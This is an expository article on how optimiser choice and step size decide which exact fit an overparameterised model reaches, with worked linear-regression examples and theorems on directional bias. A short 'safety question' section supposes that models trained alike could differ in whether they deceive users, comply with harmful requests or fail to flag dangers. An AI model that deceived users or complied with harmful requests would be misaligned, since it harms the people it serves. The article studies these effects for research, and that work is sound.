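# Implicit bias of gradient descent and the effect of optimiser choice on safety-relevant generalisation

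## How training picks one solution among many

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others, even when no explicit penalty favours them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match a set of examples. A modern neural network has so many parameters that many different settings match the examples equally well but can give different outputs on new inputs. Which setting training reaches depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes, and on the step size, which scales each change. Much of the early research concerned why large networks predict well on new data even though they could memorise their training examples. The same effect could matter for AI safety because developers check a model's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, and the model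 receives other inputs after release.

### Two parameters and one example

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares optimisers using a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). The only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 1. The model fits this example exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the solutions form a line that includes (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.2, 0.4) and (−1, 1). On the new input (1, 0), these four solutions output 1, 0, 0.2 and −1 respectively. All the solutions on the line give the same output only when the input is a multiple of (1, 2).

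A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters that many different settings of them fit the training data exactly. For linear models, this generally means having more parameters than examples. Neural networks reach this condition easily. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each, and shows experimentally that image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly.

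The squared loss measures misfit as the average of (output − answer)² over the examples. With the parameters at (0, 0), the model outputs 0 where the answer is 1, so the loss is 1. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and at (0, 0) it is (−2, −4).

We can describe the shape of the loss using the data matrix. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) defines this as XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the training inputs and Xᵀ is the transpose of X. For the single input (1, 2), the data matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This matrix turns (1, 2) into (5, 10), so the eigenvalue is 5, and turns (2, −1) into (0, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0. The training input lies entirely along the first direction, with no component along the second.

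The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the loss curves. For squared loss with n examples it equals the data matrix times 2/n, so here its eigenvalues are 10 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the direction (2, −1). The line of exact fits runs in this direction, and moving along it does not change the loss. Wu and colleagues use the two inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) as a warm-up case. The data matrix then has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the loss is four times as curved along the first axis as along the second.

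This Hessian does not depend on the parameters, so the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit of a linear model, as *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* points out. Flatness, a popular explanation of why some solutions generalise better, therefore cannot distinguish between these fits.

### Five update rules

An optimiser starts from an initial setting w and repeatedly applies one rule. In the rules below, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size.

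- **Gradient descent (GD):** w ← w − η∇L(w), with the gradient computed from all the training data.
- **Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD):** w ← w − η∇L_B(w), with the gradient computed from a small random batch B.
- **Sign descent:** w ← w − η sign(∇L(w)), which keeps only the plus or minus sign of each slope.
- **Adam:** w ← w − η m/(√v + ε), where m and v are running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, corrected for their start at zero, and ε is a tiny constant.
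- **Muon:** W ← W − ηUVᵀ, where W is a matrix of weights and USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of its accumulated gradient.

Sign descent is close to what many practitioners run, because Adam often behaves like it. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *signSGD* to reduce communication between machines, since a sign takes one bit. They found that a version with momentum (a running average of past gradients) matched Adam's accuracy and speed on large image classifiers. Kingma and Ba (2014) note in *Adam* that the ratio m/√v in Adam's formula is often near plus or minus one, so each parameter moves by roughly η whatever the size of its gradient. Multiplying all the gradients by a thousand leaves the steps unchanged.

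Muon applies a similar levelling to whole matrices. The singular values in S measure how strongly the gradient acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If they are 10 and 0.1, a GD step changes the weights a hundred times as much along the first direction as along the second; Muon replaces both values with 1. Exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates the result with a short series of matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz iterations. Theorists often study spectral gradient descent instead, which *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) defines as using the exact decomposition and no momentum. The documentation for *Muon* in PyTorch, a standard programming library, restricts the method to the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers. It leaves biases and embeddings to a method such as AdamW,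 a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

Large developers are changing optimisers now. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two language models, of 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, that the company trained on more than 32 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It used Muon for most of their modules and AdamW for the rest, citing faster convergence and more stable training. For the later model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company kept Muon but applied it separately to each attention head's query and key weights, after seeing better results that way. It also moved the large embedding tables from Adam to another rule that needs less memory. Dragutinović and colleagues argue, however, that faster optimisation can also alter the biases that shape generalisation, so a developer who switches for speed may get a model that differs in other ways.

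### Why gradient descent ends at the nearest exact fit

In the two-parameter case, GD from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 moves by −0.1 × (−2, −4) and lands on (0.2, 0.4), an exact fit, in one step. With a step size of 0.05 it reaches (0.1, 0.2) first and then halves the remaining error at every step. With 0.15 it overshoots to (0.3, 0.6) and swings back and forth with shrinking error. All three runs end at (0.2, 0.4), the point of the line closest to the start. (At 0.2 or above the error no longer shrinks, and the run never settles.)

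The general argument is short. For squared loss the gradient is

∇L(w) = (2/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

a sum of the training inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by a number. Every GD step therefore lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. Split w into a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. No step ever touches the perpendicular part, which keeps its initial value for the whole run.

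Now compare two exact fits. They give the same output on every training input, so their difference is perpendicular to all of those inputs. Hence all exact fits share the same part inside the span and differ only in the perpendicular part. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the start w₀ to an exact fit w is

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖difference inside the span‖² + ‖difference perpendicular to it‖².

The first term is the same for every exact fit, and the second is zero only for the fit whose perpendicular part equals that of the start. GD can reach no other exact fit, so if it converges to an exact fit, it converges to the one nearest the start. When the start is zero, the nearest fit is also the shortest, which is why it is called the minimum-norm solution.

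The solution GD reaches depends on where it starts. From (0, 1), it ends at (−0.2, 0.6), which also satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. On the new input (1, 0), this solution outputs −0.2, while the one reached from zero outputs 0.2.

Mini-batch SGD obeys the same argument, because the gradient of a batch is also a sum of training inputs. So does GD with momentum from a start of zero. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that for squared loss, and any loss with a single finite minimum per example, the end point depends on the start alone: step size, momentum and batch size drop out. (Logistic loss, common in classification, has no finite minimum, and the matching results concern max-margin classifiers, which keep every training example as far as possible from the boundary.)

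The result also covers kernel models, which are linear in a fixed set of features computed from the input. The minimum-norm solution has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients solve Kα = y and K is the matrix of inner products between training inputs. In the small case, K is 5, α is 1/5, and w is (1, 2)/5. The same derivation applies to kernel models, with features in place of raw inputs.

The argument fails for Adam from the first step. Adam divides each slope by that slope's own recent size, which turns (−2, −4) into (−1, −1). The weights therefore move along (1, 1), which is not a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the update leaves the span and the perpendicular part changes. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that if an exact fit exists whose entries all have the same size, with signs matching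 those of Xy (each input weighted by its answer, then summed), then Adam and its relatives AdaGrad and RMSProp converge to that fit when started from zero. Here that fit is (1/3, 1/3).

| Exact fit | Optimisers that reach it from zero | Length | Largest entry | Output on (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | GD, SGD, Muon | 0.447 | 0.400 | −0.2 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | Adam, sign descent | 0.471 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
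| (1, 0) | none of the five | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adam's fit has a larger Euclidean norm than GD's, but of all the exact fits it has the smallest max norm (the largest absolute value of any entry). Muon is grouped with GD only because the weights here form a single row, so making the singular values equal just rescales the gradient. With larger matrices, their updates differ. Sign descent and Muon also need a decreasing step size to converge, because their steps don't shrink on their own.

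The solution is independent of the step size only for GD and a few related methods. Gunasekar and colleagues ran natural gradient descent on the same single example, starting from parameters (1, 1). This method multiplies the gradient by a matrix that depends on the current parameters. Their version multiplies each component of the gradient by the current value of its parameter. Infinitely small steps lead to (0.5, 0.25), while one step of size 0.1 leads to (0.6, 0.2), where the run stops because the fit is also exact.

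The minimum-norm solution is not necessarily a good one. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that the minimum-norm kernel fit on the MNIST set of handwritten digits has a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Standard preprocessing of the images raises the norm to 390 but lowers the error to 0.6%. The theorem identifies the fit that GD reaches, but how well that fit does on new inputs depends on the data and the features.

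### The safety question

Suppose a developer trains two models from the same initial weights on the same data, but with different optimisers or step sizes, and compares them at the same loss so that neither fits the data better. The models behave alike on everything in training. On a request unlike the training data, one refuses to help with something harmful and the other complies, or one deceives its user or fails to flag a danger that the other reports. Did the change in optimiser or step size cause this difference?

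In the two-parameter case, the choice of optimiser changed how the model behaved on a new input. If a positive output means compliance and a negative one means refusal, the model trained with GD refuses on the input (3, −2) and the model trained with Adam complies, though both fit the training example perfectly. For a language model, comparing one run of each optimiser would not be enough to show such an effect, because two runs of the same optimiser with different random starts or data orders can also differ. The difference between optimisers has to be larger than that variation, and it has to appear in behaviour that matters for safety, such as emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

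Alignment researchers commonly accept that models with equal training performance can differ. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can match on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, so standard testing gives too little assurance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that a finite amount of feedback does not guarantee that a model learns the intended objective or that its good behaviour persists under other conditions. Neither argument singles out the optimiser. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasise the training data, which most alignment methods work by reshaping, and the optimiser may have only a small influence on which solution training picks.

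### Speed, path and final function

The statement that the optimiser matters can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An optimiser can change the speed of training. In the small case, GD needs ten steps to cut the error a thousandfold with a step size of 0.05 and one step with 0.1, but the finished models are identical. Speed does distort comparisons that stop both runs after a fixed number of steps. The slower run is then less trained, and a difference in behaviour may reflect only that.

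On overparameterised linear regression, gradient descent (GD) and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) end at the same minimum-norm solution but can approach it along different eigenvectors of the data matrix, an effect called directional bias. This difference in path affects the model a developer gets only if training stops before convergence, as it usually does in practice.

The choice of optimiser can also change the final function, the rule the trained model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Wilson and colleagues showed this with a constructed classification problem. The first feature of each input is the correct label, +1 or −1, and the second and third are always 1. Each positive example also has one private feature, which no other example shares, and each negative example has five. When positive examples are in the majority, the adaptive methods fit the training data exactly, and every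 weight on a feature seen in training is +1/4 or −1/4. A new example has none of the training examples' private features, so only the first three weights affect the output, which is (label + 2)/4. This is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one, both above zero, so the model calls every new example positive. GD and SGD, starting from the same weights and using the same data, make no errors on new examples. The case is extreme by design, but it proves that the optimiser alone can determine whether a model that fits its training data perfectly also classifies new examples correctly.

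Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, blame the field's habit of judging optimisers by speed on a picture from convex optimisation, where the loss is a single bowl and every method that works reaches the bottom. They argue that neural networks have many minima and that different optimisers reach qualitatively different ones. But convexity alone does not guarantee that optimisers reach the same solution. The squared loss of a linear model is convex, yet Adam and GD still reach different solutions because its minima form a line. A unique minimum would make the result of a finished run independent of the optimiser, but overparameterised models do not have one.

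Neural networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its outputs. Claims about the final function therefore need a comparison of outputs. *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* (2020) makes this comparison theoretically for very wide networks under squared loss, using an approximate formula for the trained network's output under adaptive methods. Its worked example, again with a single training point, shows that AdaGrad can reach a different minimiser from GD.

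## Theorems on linear regression: how GD and SGD approach one solution

GD and SGD reach the same solution in overparameterised linear regression, but Wu and colleagues proved that they can approach it from different directions. The remaining error is the vector between the current weights and that solution. If SGD starts with a moderately large step size and later switches to a small one, its remaining error can come to lie along the eigenvector of the data matrix with the largest eigenvalue. With the same step sizes, GD's remaining error lies along the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

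The phrase "extreme-eigenvalue solutions" is therefore misleading, because the extreme eigenvalues describe only the directions of the remaining error. Wu and colleagues summarise this in their conference slides as "same limits, different convergence directions".

### The two-example case, step by step

Wu and colleagues' warm-up case has two training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct answer to both is 0. The only exact fit is (0, 0), so the weights are themselves the remaining error. The loss is

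L(w) = ½(4w₁² + w₂²),

and its gradient is (4w₁, w₂). One GD step with step size η multiplies w₁ by 1 − 4η and w₂ by 1 − η.

SGD with a batch size of one uses a single example at each step. The loss on (2, 0) is 4w₁², with gradient (8w₁, 0), and the loss on (0, 1) is w₂², with gradient (0, 2w₂). In one epoch (one pass through the data), SGD therefore multiplies w₁ by 1 − 8η and w₂ by 1 − 2η. The numbers 8 and 2 are twice those for GD because GD averages the two losses, and since each example affects only one weight, averaging halves the curvature along each axis.

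Wu and colleagues start both methods at (0.6, 0.6) with a step size of 1.1/4 = 0.275 and later reduce it to 0.1/4 = 0.025. The table gives the number by which each epoch multiplies the error.

| Method and step size | Error along (1, 0), eigenvalue 4 | Error along (0, 1), eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GD, 0.275 | −0.1 | 0.725 |
| GD, 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| SGD, 0.275 | −1.2 | 0.45 |
| SGD, 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

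Each large GD step removes nine tenths of the error along the first axis but only about a quarter along the second. After a few steps, almost all the remaining error lies along (0, 1), the small-eigenvalue direction. The small step also shrinks the error along the first axis faster than along the second, so GD continues to approach the solution along (0, 1).

SGD overshoots along the first axis, so each large-step epoch flips the sign of w₁ and increases its magnitude by 20%, while w₂ shrinks by more than half. Ten such epochs take the weights from (0.6, 0.6) to about (3.7, 0.0002), and the training loss rises from 0.9 to about 28. Twenty small-step epochs then reduce the weights to about (0.043, 0.00007), and nearly all the remaining error lies along (1, 0), the large-eigenvalue direction.

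At that point SGD's training loss is about 0.0037. GD reaches nearly the same loss, 0.0038, after six large steps, when its weights are about (0.0000006, 0.087). If training stops there, SGD's error is on the example (2, 0) and GD's is on (0, 1).

SGD's bias towards the large-eigenvalue direction is temporary. In the small-step phase, each epoch multiplies the error in that direction by 0.8 and the error in the small-eigenvalue direction by 0.95, so the error in the small-eigenvalue direction eventually becomes the larger of the two.

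| Small-step epochs after ten large-step epochs | SGD error along (1, 0) | SGD error along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 0.00020 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.000073 |
| 57 | 0.000011 | 0.000011 |
| 100 | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000012 |

The two errors are equal after about 57 small-step epochs. SGD's error then turns towards the small-eigenvalue direction, as GD's did from the beginning, and after 100 epochs the second error is about 1,600 times the first.

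A longer large-step phase delays the return, with each extra large-step epoch adding about 5.7 small-step epochs before the errors are equal. In this example, Wu and colleagues use 100 large-step epochs followed by 700 small-step epochs. By the same arithmetic, the errors become equal about 571 epochs into the small-step phase, when each is around 10⁻⁴⁸. No practical run would continue that far, so although the bias is temporary, a developer who stopped at any ordinary loss would see only the large-eigenvalue direction.

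Randomness has no effect in this example because the two inputs are perpendicular, so a step on one does not change the fit to the other and their order does not matter. An SGD epoch with step size η has the same effect as one GD step of size 2η, and a GD step of 0.55 would also multiply the errors by −1.2 and 0.45. The two methods go in opposite directions because the same step size is effectively twice as large for SGD.

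### Three theorems and their step sizes

Wu and colleagues extend the example to n training inputs of d numbers each. They assume that each input points in a uniformly random direction and has a length of at most 1, independent of its direction. They also assume that a true linear rule generates the answers without noise, though they note that the results generalise easily to noise that is independent of the inputs. The dimension d must be far larger than n, at least some polynomial in n that is large enough to make ν = n/√d small.

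Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the squared lengths of the inputs, from longest to shortest. The theorems require s₁ to exceed s₂, and sₙ₋₁ to exceed sₙ, by a margin of order ν. They also require the starting weights to have nonzero error on every training example, which is true of a random start with probability one.

To measure direction, Wu and colleagues use the Rayleigh quotient. For a remaining error e inside the span of the training inputs, it is

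eᵀXXᵀe / ‖e‖²,

where XXᵀ is the data matrix. The quotient is an average of the data matrix's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared error along each eigenvector. In the two-example case it is 4 when all the error lies along (1, 0), 1 when all of it lies along (0, 1), and 2.5 when the two errors are equal. Let γ₁ be the largest eigenvalue and γₙ the smallest non-zero one. The theorems place the quotient within a small fraction ε of one of these two extremes, with high probability.

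| Theorem | Method | Step size, up to corrections of order ν | Rayleigh quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SGD with batch size b | between b/s₁ and b/s₂, later below b/(2s₁) | at least (1 − ε)γ₁ |
| 2 | GD | below n/(2s₁) throughout | at most (1 + ε)γₙ |
| 3 | SGD with batch size b | below b/(2s₁) throughout | at most (1 + ε)γₙ |

The limits in Theorem 1 come from the same calculation as in the two-example case. When a batch of b examples includes input i, a step multiplies the error along that input by about 1 − 2ηsᵢ/b, which is below −1 when η is larger than b/sᵢ. A step size between b/s₁ and b/s₂ therefore makes the error grow along the longest input and shrink along all the others. The later step size is small enough to shrink the error along every input.

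Both limits are proportional to the batch size. Wu and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the linear scaling rule, the practice of doubling the initial step size when the batch size doubles. They also extend Theorem 1 to larger steps. If the step size is between b/sᵣ and b/sᵣ₊₁, the remaining error ends up in the span of the top r eigenvectors, not just along the first.

GD and SGD approach the solution along different directions at the same step size only where the ranges in Theorems 1 and 2 overlap. This requires b/s₁ to be below n/(2s₁), so the batch must contain less than about half of the training set. SGD must also start with a large step size, because Theorem 3 shows that with a small step size throughout, it follows the small-eigenvalue direction, as GD does.

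The guarantees also differ in how long they last. Under Theorems 2 and 3, the error stays near the smallest-eigenvalue direction after order log(1/ε) steps. Theorem 1 guarantees only that, for some lengths of the two phases, the error is near the largest-eigenvalue direction when the second phase ends.

The proof of Theorem 1 shows why. It divides the remaining error into the part B along the component of the longest input that is perpendicular to all the other inputs, and the part A in the span of those other inputs. In an epoch,

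A → at most q₋₁A + ξB, and B → between q₁B − ξA and q₁B + ξA,

where the small number ξ measures how much the inputs overlap. During the large-step phase q₁ is above 1 and q₋₁ is below 1, so B grows and A shrinks until the overlap term limits it. In the small-step phase both numbers are below 1, but q₁ is the smaller of the two. B is then much larger than A but shrinks at a faster rate, and the proof stops the run while B is still the larger. If training continues, it is an ordinary run of small-step SGD, and Theorem 3 describes where such runs go.

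Because q₁ is above 1, the training loss must eventually rise in the large-step phase. Wu and colleagues compare this phase to the common practice of keeping SGD at a high step size after the loss has stopped falling. They point to a well-known image-classification run that continued for nearly 100,000 steps on such a plateau, and suggest that SGD was fitting the small-eigenvalue directions during that time. The comparison is loose, because the linear model's loss would grow exponentially over such a period, and something that the model leaves out must keep a neural network's loss level.

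### Why SGD fits the longest example last

In very high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cosine of the angle between any two of the n inputs is smaller in size than

2√(log(2n²/δ)/d).

The matrix of inner products between the inputs, XᵀX, therefore has the squared lengths s₁, …, sₙ on its diagonal and numbers close to zero elsewhere. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the data matrix, and each of these is close to one of the squared lengths by the Gershgorin circle theorem. When a squared length is well separated from the others, the matching eigenvector of the data matrix points almost exactly along the corresponding training input.

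"The largest-eigenvalue direction" in Theorem 1 is thus roughly the direction of the longest training example. SGD with the large first step fits the longest example last, and GD fits the shortest one last. Neither direction represents a pattern that many examples share, so the theorems don't cover large-eigenvalue directions that are broad features of a dataset, such as the overall brightness of images.

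The gap between GD and SGD also depends on the inputs being nearly perpendicular. If the n inputs are perpendicular, each example's loss curves only along its own input, so the average loss is n times flatter in that direction than the example's own loss. GD can therefore take steps about n times as large as single-example SGD before it overshoots. If the inputs are instead all copies of one vector x, each example's loss and the average loss both have curvature 2‖x‖² along x, so GD and SGD become unstable at the same step size. Real datasets lie between these two cases. In *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022) make the related criticism that Wu and colleagues' analysis relies on a linear model, inputs with no preferred direction, and a dimension large enough to make all the data points roughly perpendicular.

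### A synthetic test and the extension to kernels

Wu and colleagues tested the theorems on artificial data with 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. They drew the length of each input uniformly between 0.5 and 1, started the weights at zero and gave SGD a batch size of one. The small-step runs used a step size of 0.2 for 10,000 epochs, and the moderate-step runs used 1.05 for 2,000 epochs and then 0.1 for another 1,000. The Rayleigh quotient reached its maximum for SGD with the moderate schedule. It reached its minimum for SGD with the small step and for GD with either schedule, as the three theorems predict.

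This test lies well outside the conditions of the proofs. With 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions, ν = n/√d is 1, which is not small. One of the formal conditions requires 3n times the bound on the cosines to be less than the smallest squared length, which here can be as low as 0.25. Meeting that condition for 100 examples with 95% probability would take about 70 million dimensions. The step of 1.05 also overshoots on any input longer than about 0.976, and about five of the 100 inputs would normally be that long. The effect therefore appears under much looser conditions than the theorems require, at least for inputs with random directions. The test does not include inputs that share strong common components.

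Luo, Huo and Mei (2022) extended Theorems 1 and 2 to kernel models in *The Directional Bias Helps Stochastic Gradient Descent to Generalize in Kernel Regression Models*. Their model is a sum of kernel functions, one for each training input, weighted by α. They train α on the loss ‖y − Kα‖²/(2n), where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. They replace the assumption of perpendicular inputs with the assumption that K's off-diagonal entries are tiny compared with its diagonal entries.

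Let k₁ and k₂ be the two largest diagonal entries. SGD must start with a step size between about 2/k₁² and 2/k₂² and finish with one below about 1/k₁². Its remaining error in α then lies close to the eigenvector of K with the largest eigenvalue, while GD's error lies close to the eigenvector with the smallest. In a simulation with ten training points and a polynomial kernel, SGD with the moderate schedule again had the larger Rayleigh quotient.

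The range of step sizes for the first phase can be empty. With a Gaussian kernel, one of the most common choices, every diagonal entry is exactly 1, so k₁ equals k₂ and no step size lies between the two limits. The polynomial kernel in the simulation avoids this problem because its diagonal entries depend on the lengths of the inputs.

The results for GD are much more general. Luo and colleagues point out that their GD result does not need the off-diagonal entries to be small, since they use that assumption only to bound the step size. For any squared loss, GD with step size η multiplies the error along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue h by 1 − ηh at each step. When η is below one over the largest eigenvalue, these factors are all positive and the smallest eigenvalue has the factor closest to 1, so the error in that direction lasts longest. Small-step SGD also behaves this way in settings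 quite different from Wu and colleagues'. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Alpay and Battaglia, 2026) extends the small-step result to regression with complex-valued parameters and more equations than unknowns. It uses the link between SGD and the random Kaczmarz method, which solves a linear system by satisfying one randomly chosen equation at a time.

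### Gradient descent with steps near the stability limit

GD can also approach a solution along the largest-eigenvalue direction if its step size is close to the largest at which it converges. *On the Convergence Direction of Gradient Descent* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this for smooth loss functions in general. Its opening example is x²/2 + 2y², which has curvatures 1 and 4, the same as in Wu and colleagues' example, so one table can show how GD behaves in both as the step size grows.

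| GD step size | Factor for curvature 1 | Factor for curvature 4 | Where the error ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | along curvature 1 |
| 0.275 | 0.725 | −0.1 | along curvature 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | neither direction wins |
| 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.68 | along curvature 4, alternating in sign |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | −1.2 | grows along curvature 4 |

Chen and colleagues ran the example with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.42. The direction of approach changes at 0.4, which is also the fixed step size with the fastest worst-case convergence, because at any other step size one of the two errors shrinks more slowly. At 0.5 and above, GD does not converge. The last row has the same factors as SGD with a step size of 0.275, because SGD's effective step size in that example is twice the nominal one.

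The general result concerns a loss near an isolated minimum. Let h_min and h_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian there. (Chen and colleagues call them λ₁ and λₙ, numbering from the smallest up, whereas Wu and colleagues number from the largest down.) For almost every start from which GD converges to this minimum, there are two cases:

- If η < 2/(h_min + h_max), the remaining error settles into one fixed direction, that of the smallest eigenvalue.
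- If 2/(h_min + h_max) < η < 2/h_max, the remaining error settles onto the line of the largest eigenvalue and changes sign at every step.

This second behaviour lasts as long as GD runs at that step size. SGD's bias in Theorem 1 begins to fade once the step size drops.

Chen and colleagues' result covers the GD steps in Wu and colleagues' warm-up case, but Theorem 2 does not. With two training examples and s₁ = 4, Theorem 2 would allow GD steps only up to 0.25, and the step in the example is 0.275. Wu and colleagues choose moderate steps between 0.25 and 0.4 for that case. Chen and colleagues' threshold is exactly 0.4, so GD always follows the small-eigenvalue direction in this range.

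The theorem requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive and the smallest and largest to be distinct from the rest. An overparameterised model fails this requirement because its Hessian has zero eigenvalues along the set of exact fits. This problem is easy to fix for linear regression because GD never leaves the span of the training inputs, where all the eigenvalues are positive. No such fix is available for neural networks in general. Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image set with GD, SGD with momentum and Adam. They found that successive updates came to point in nearly the same direction when the loss fell steadily. They measured only the angle between successive updates, so the experiment does not show which eigenvector the updates followed.

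Wu and colleagues had considered large GD steps and dismissed them as impractical. Theorem 1 formally includes GD as the case where the batch is the whole training set, b = n. The first step size then has to exceed n/s₁, which is at least n because no input is longer than 1. They argue that such large steps would be numerically unstable on large datasets, so no legitimate step size makes GD approach the solution along the large-eigenvalue directions.

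This remark is too strong as a statement about what GD can do. With nearly perpendicular inputs, n/s₁ is about 2/h_max, which is the stability limit. Chen and colleagues' range lies just below that limit, where GD converges without any later reduction of the step size. The remark holds up better as a description of practice on this kind of data. In the synthetic test, Chen and colleagues' range for GD would run from step sizes of roughly 80 to 100, while SGD showed the effect at 1.05. The range is also narrow when the curvatures are very unequal. It covers a fraction h_min/(h_min + h_max) of the step sizes at which GD converges, which is a fifth for curvatures of 1 and 4 but only about a millionth when the largest curvature is a million times the smallest.

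Steps need to grow with n here because the inputs are perpendicular, and averaging over more of them keeps flattening the loss. When inputs share directions, the curvature of the average loss need not fall as the dataset grows, so the stability limit and the threshold just below it need not rise. Beugnot and colleagues found the same threshold for GD on squared losses, including kernel models, four years before Chen and colleagues, without using random batches or assuming perpendicular inputs. They describe their "large" step sizes as close to divergence, but also cite an observation that neural networks trained by GD often operate near the point where h_max is 2/η. If so, steps close to the limit may be ordinary for neural networks even though they look extreme in linear regression.

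Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, had already built an example with GD alone, and it motivated Wu and colleagues' work. Each input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and a linear rule with two weights gives the answers. The training set has three samples. With probability 3/4 they are not all the same, so one input appears twice and the other once. Suppose (1, 0) appears twice, and let e₁ and e₂ be the remaining errors in the two weights. Then

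training loss = ⅔e₁² + ⅓e₂², and test loss = ½e₁² + ½e₂².

Nakkiran compares two step-size schedules that stop at the same small training loss ε. The first uses infinitesimal steps throughout. It reduces e₁ twice as fast as e₂, so nearly all of the remaining loss comes from e₂. The second starts with a step size of 1.5, exactly the stability limit, and finishes with infinitesimal steps. Each large step multiplies e₁ by −1 and e₂ by 0, so e₁ flips sign without shrinking while e₂ vanishes. The infinitesimal steps then reduce e₁ until the training loss is ε.

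| Schedule | Remaining error at training loss ε | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps throughout | almost all in e₂, with e₂² ≈ 3ε | about 1.5ε |
| Large steps, then small ones | almost all in e₁, with e₁² ≈ 1.5ε | about 0.75ε |

The step size schedule alone halves the test loss. Wu and colleagues prove a similar separation between SGD and GD in their Theorem 4, but object that Nakkiran's large step grows in proportion to the number of samples. It does in Wu and colleagues' setting, where the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Nakkiran's own problem has only two possible inputs, and each makes up about half of the dataset as it grows. The curvature then settles near 1 in both directions, and the stability limit settles near 2 instead of growing with the number of samples. But the training loss also approaches the test loss, and the benefit of the large step disappears.

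Nakkiran calls the example a toy. It has one minimum, whereas a neural network has many, and a large initial step may also affect which one training reaches. The result depends on stopping early. If training continued to zero loss, both schedules would reach the true weights.

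## Theorems on unseen inputs: when the remaining error matters

When training stops before the loss reaches zero, the direction of the remaining error affects how well the model does on new inputs. Wu and colleagues quantify this in their Theorem 4, which compares the optimisers at equal training loss. SGD with a moderately large step size followed by a small one ends within a small fraction of the lowest test error possible at its training loss. GD and SGD with small steps throughout both exceed that minimum by a factor of nearly γ₁/γₙ, the ratio of the data matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest non-zero one.

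### Equal training loss, different test error

Let e₁, …, eₙ be the components of the remaining error along the data matrix's eigenvectors. The training loss weights each squared component by its eigenvalue:

training loss = (γ₁e₁² + … + γₙeₙ²)/n.

Wu and colleagues assume that new inputs spread evenly over all directions. Every direction then has the same mean square μ, and the part of the test error that training can reduce is

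test error = μ(e₁² + … + eₙ²).

Suppose training stops at loss α with all the error along eigenvector i. Then eᵢ² = nα/γᵢ, and the test error is μnα/γᵢ. The loss is more sensitive to error along directions with large eigenvalues, so the same loss corresponds to a smaller error there. The test error is therefore lowest, at μnα/γ₁, when the error lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and highest, at μnα/γₙ, when it lies along the one with the smallest. By Theorems 1 to 3, SGD with the moderate schedule ends near the lowest value and the other methods end near the highest.

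Both limits are proportional to α, so the difference vanishes at zero training loss. But the loss may have to be extremely low before the difference becomes small. If γₙ is 0.0001, a summed loss nα of 0.0001 still allows an error of length 1 along that direction.

Theorem 4 also leaves out the part of the test error that neither optimiser can change, which comes from the component of the starting error perpendicular to all the training inputs. The inputs point in random directions, so on average their span contains only a fraction n/d of the starting error's squared length. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic test, with 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, this fraction is 1%. The other 99% of the initial test error remains whichever optimiser is used, and the factor γ₁/γₙ applies only to what training leaves of the 1%. The theorem requires d to be far larger than n, so whenever it applies, the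 difference between the optimisers is a small part of the total test error.
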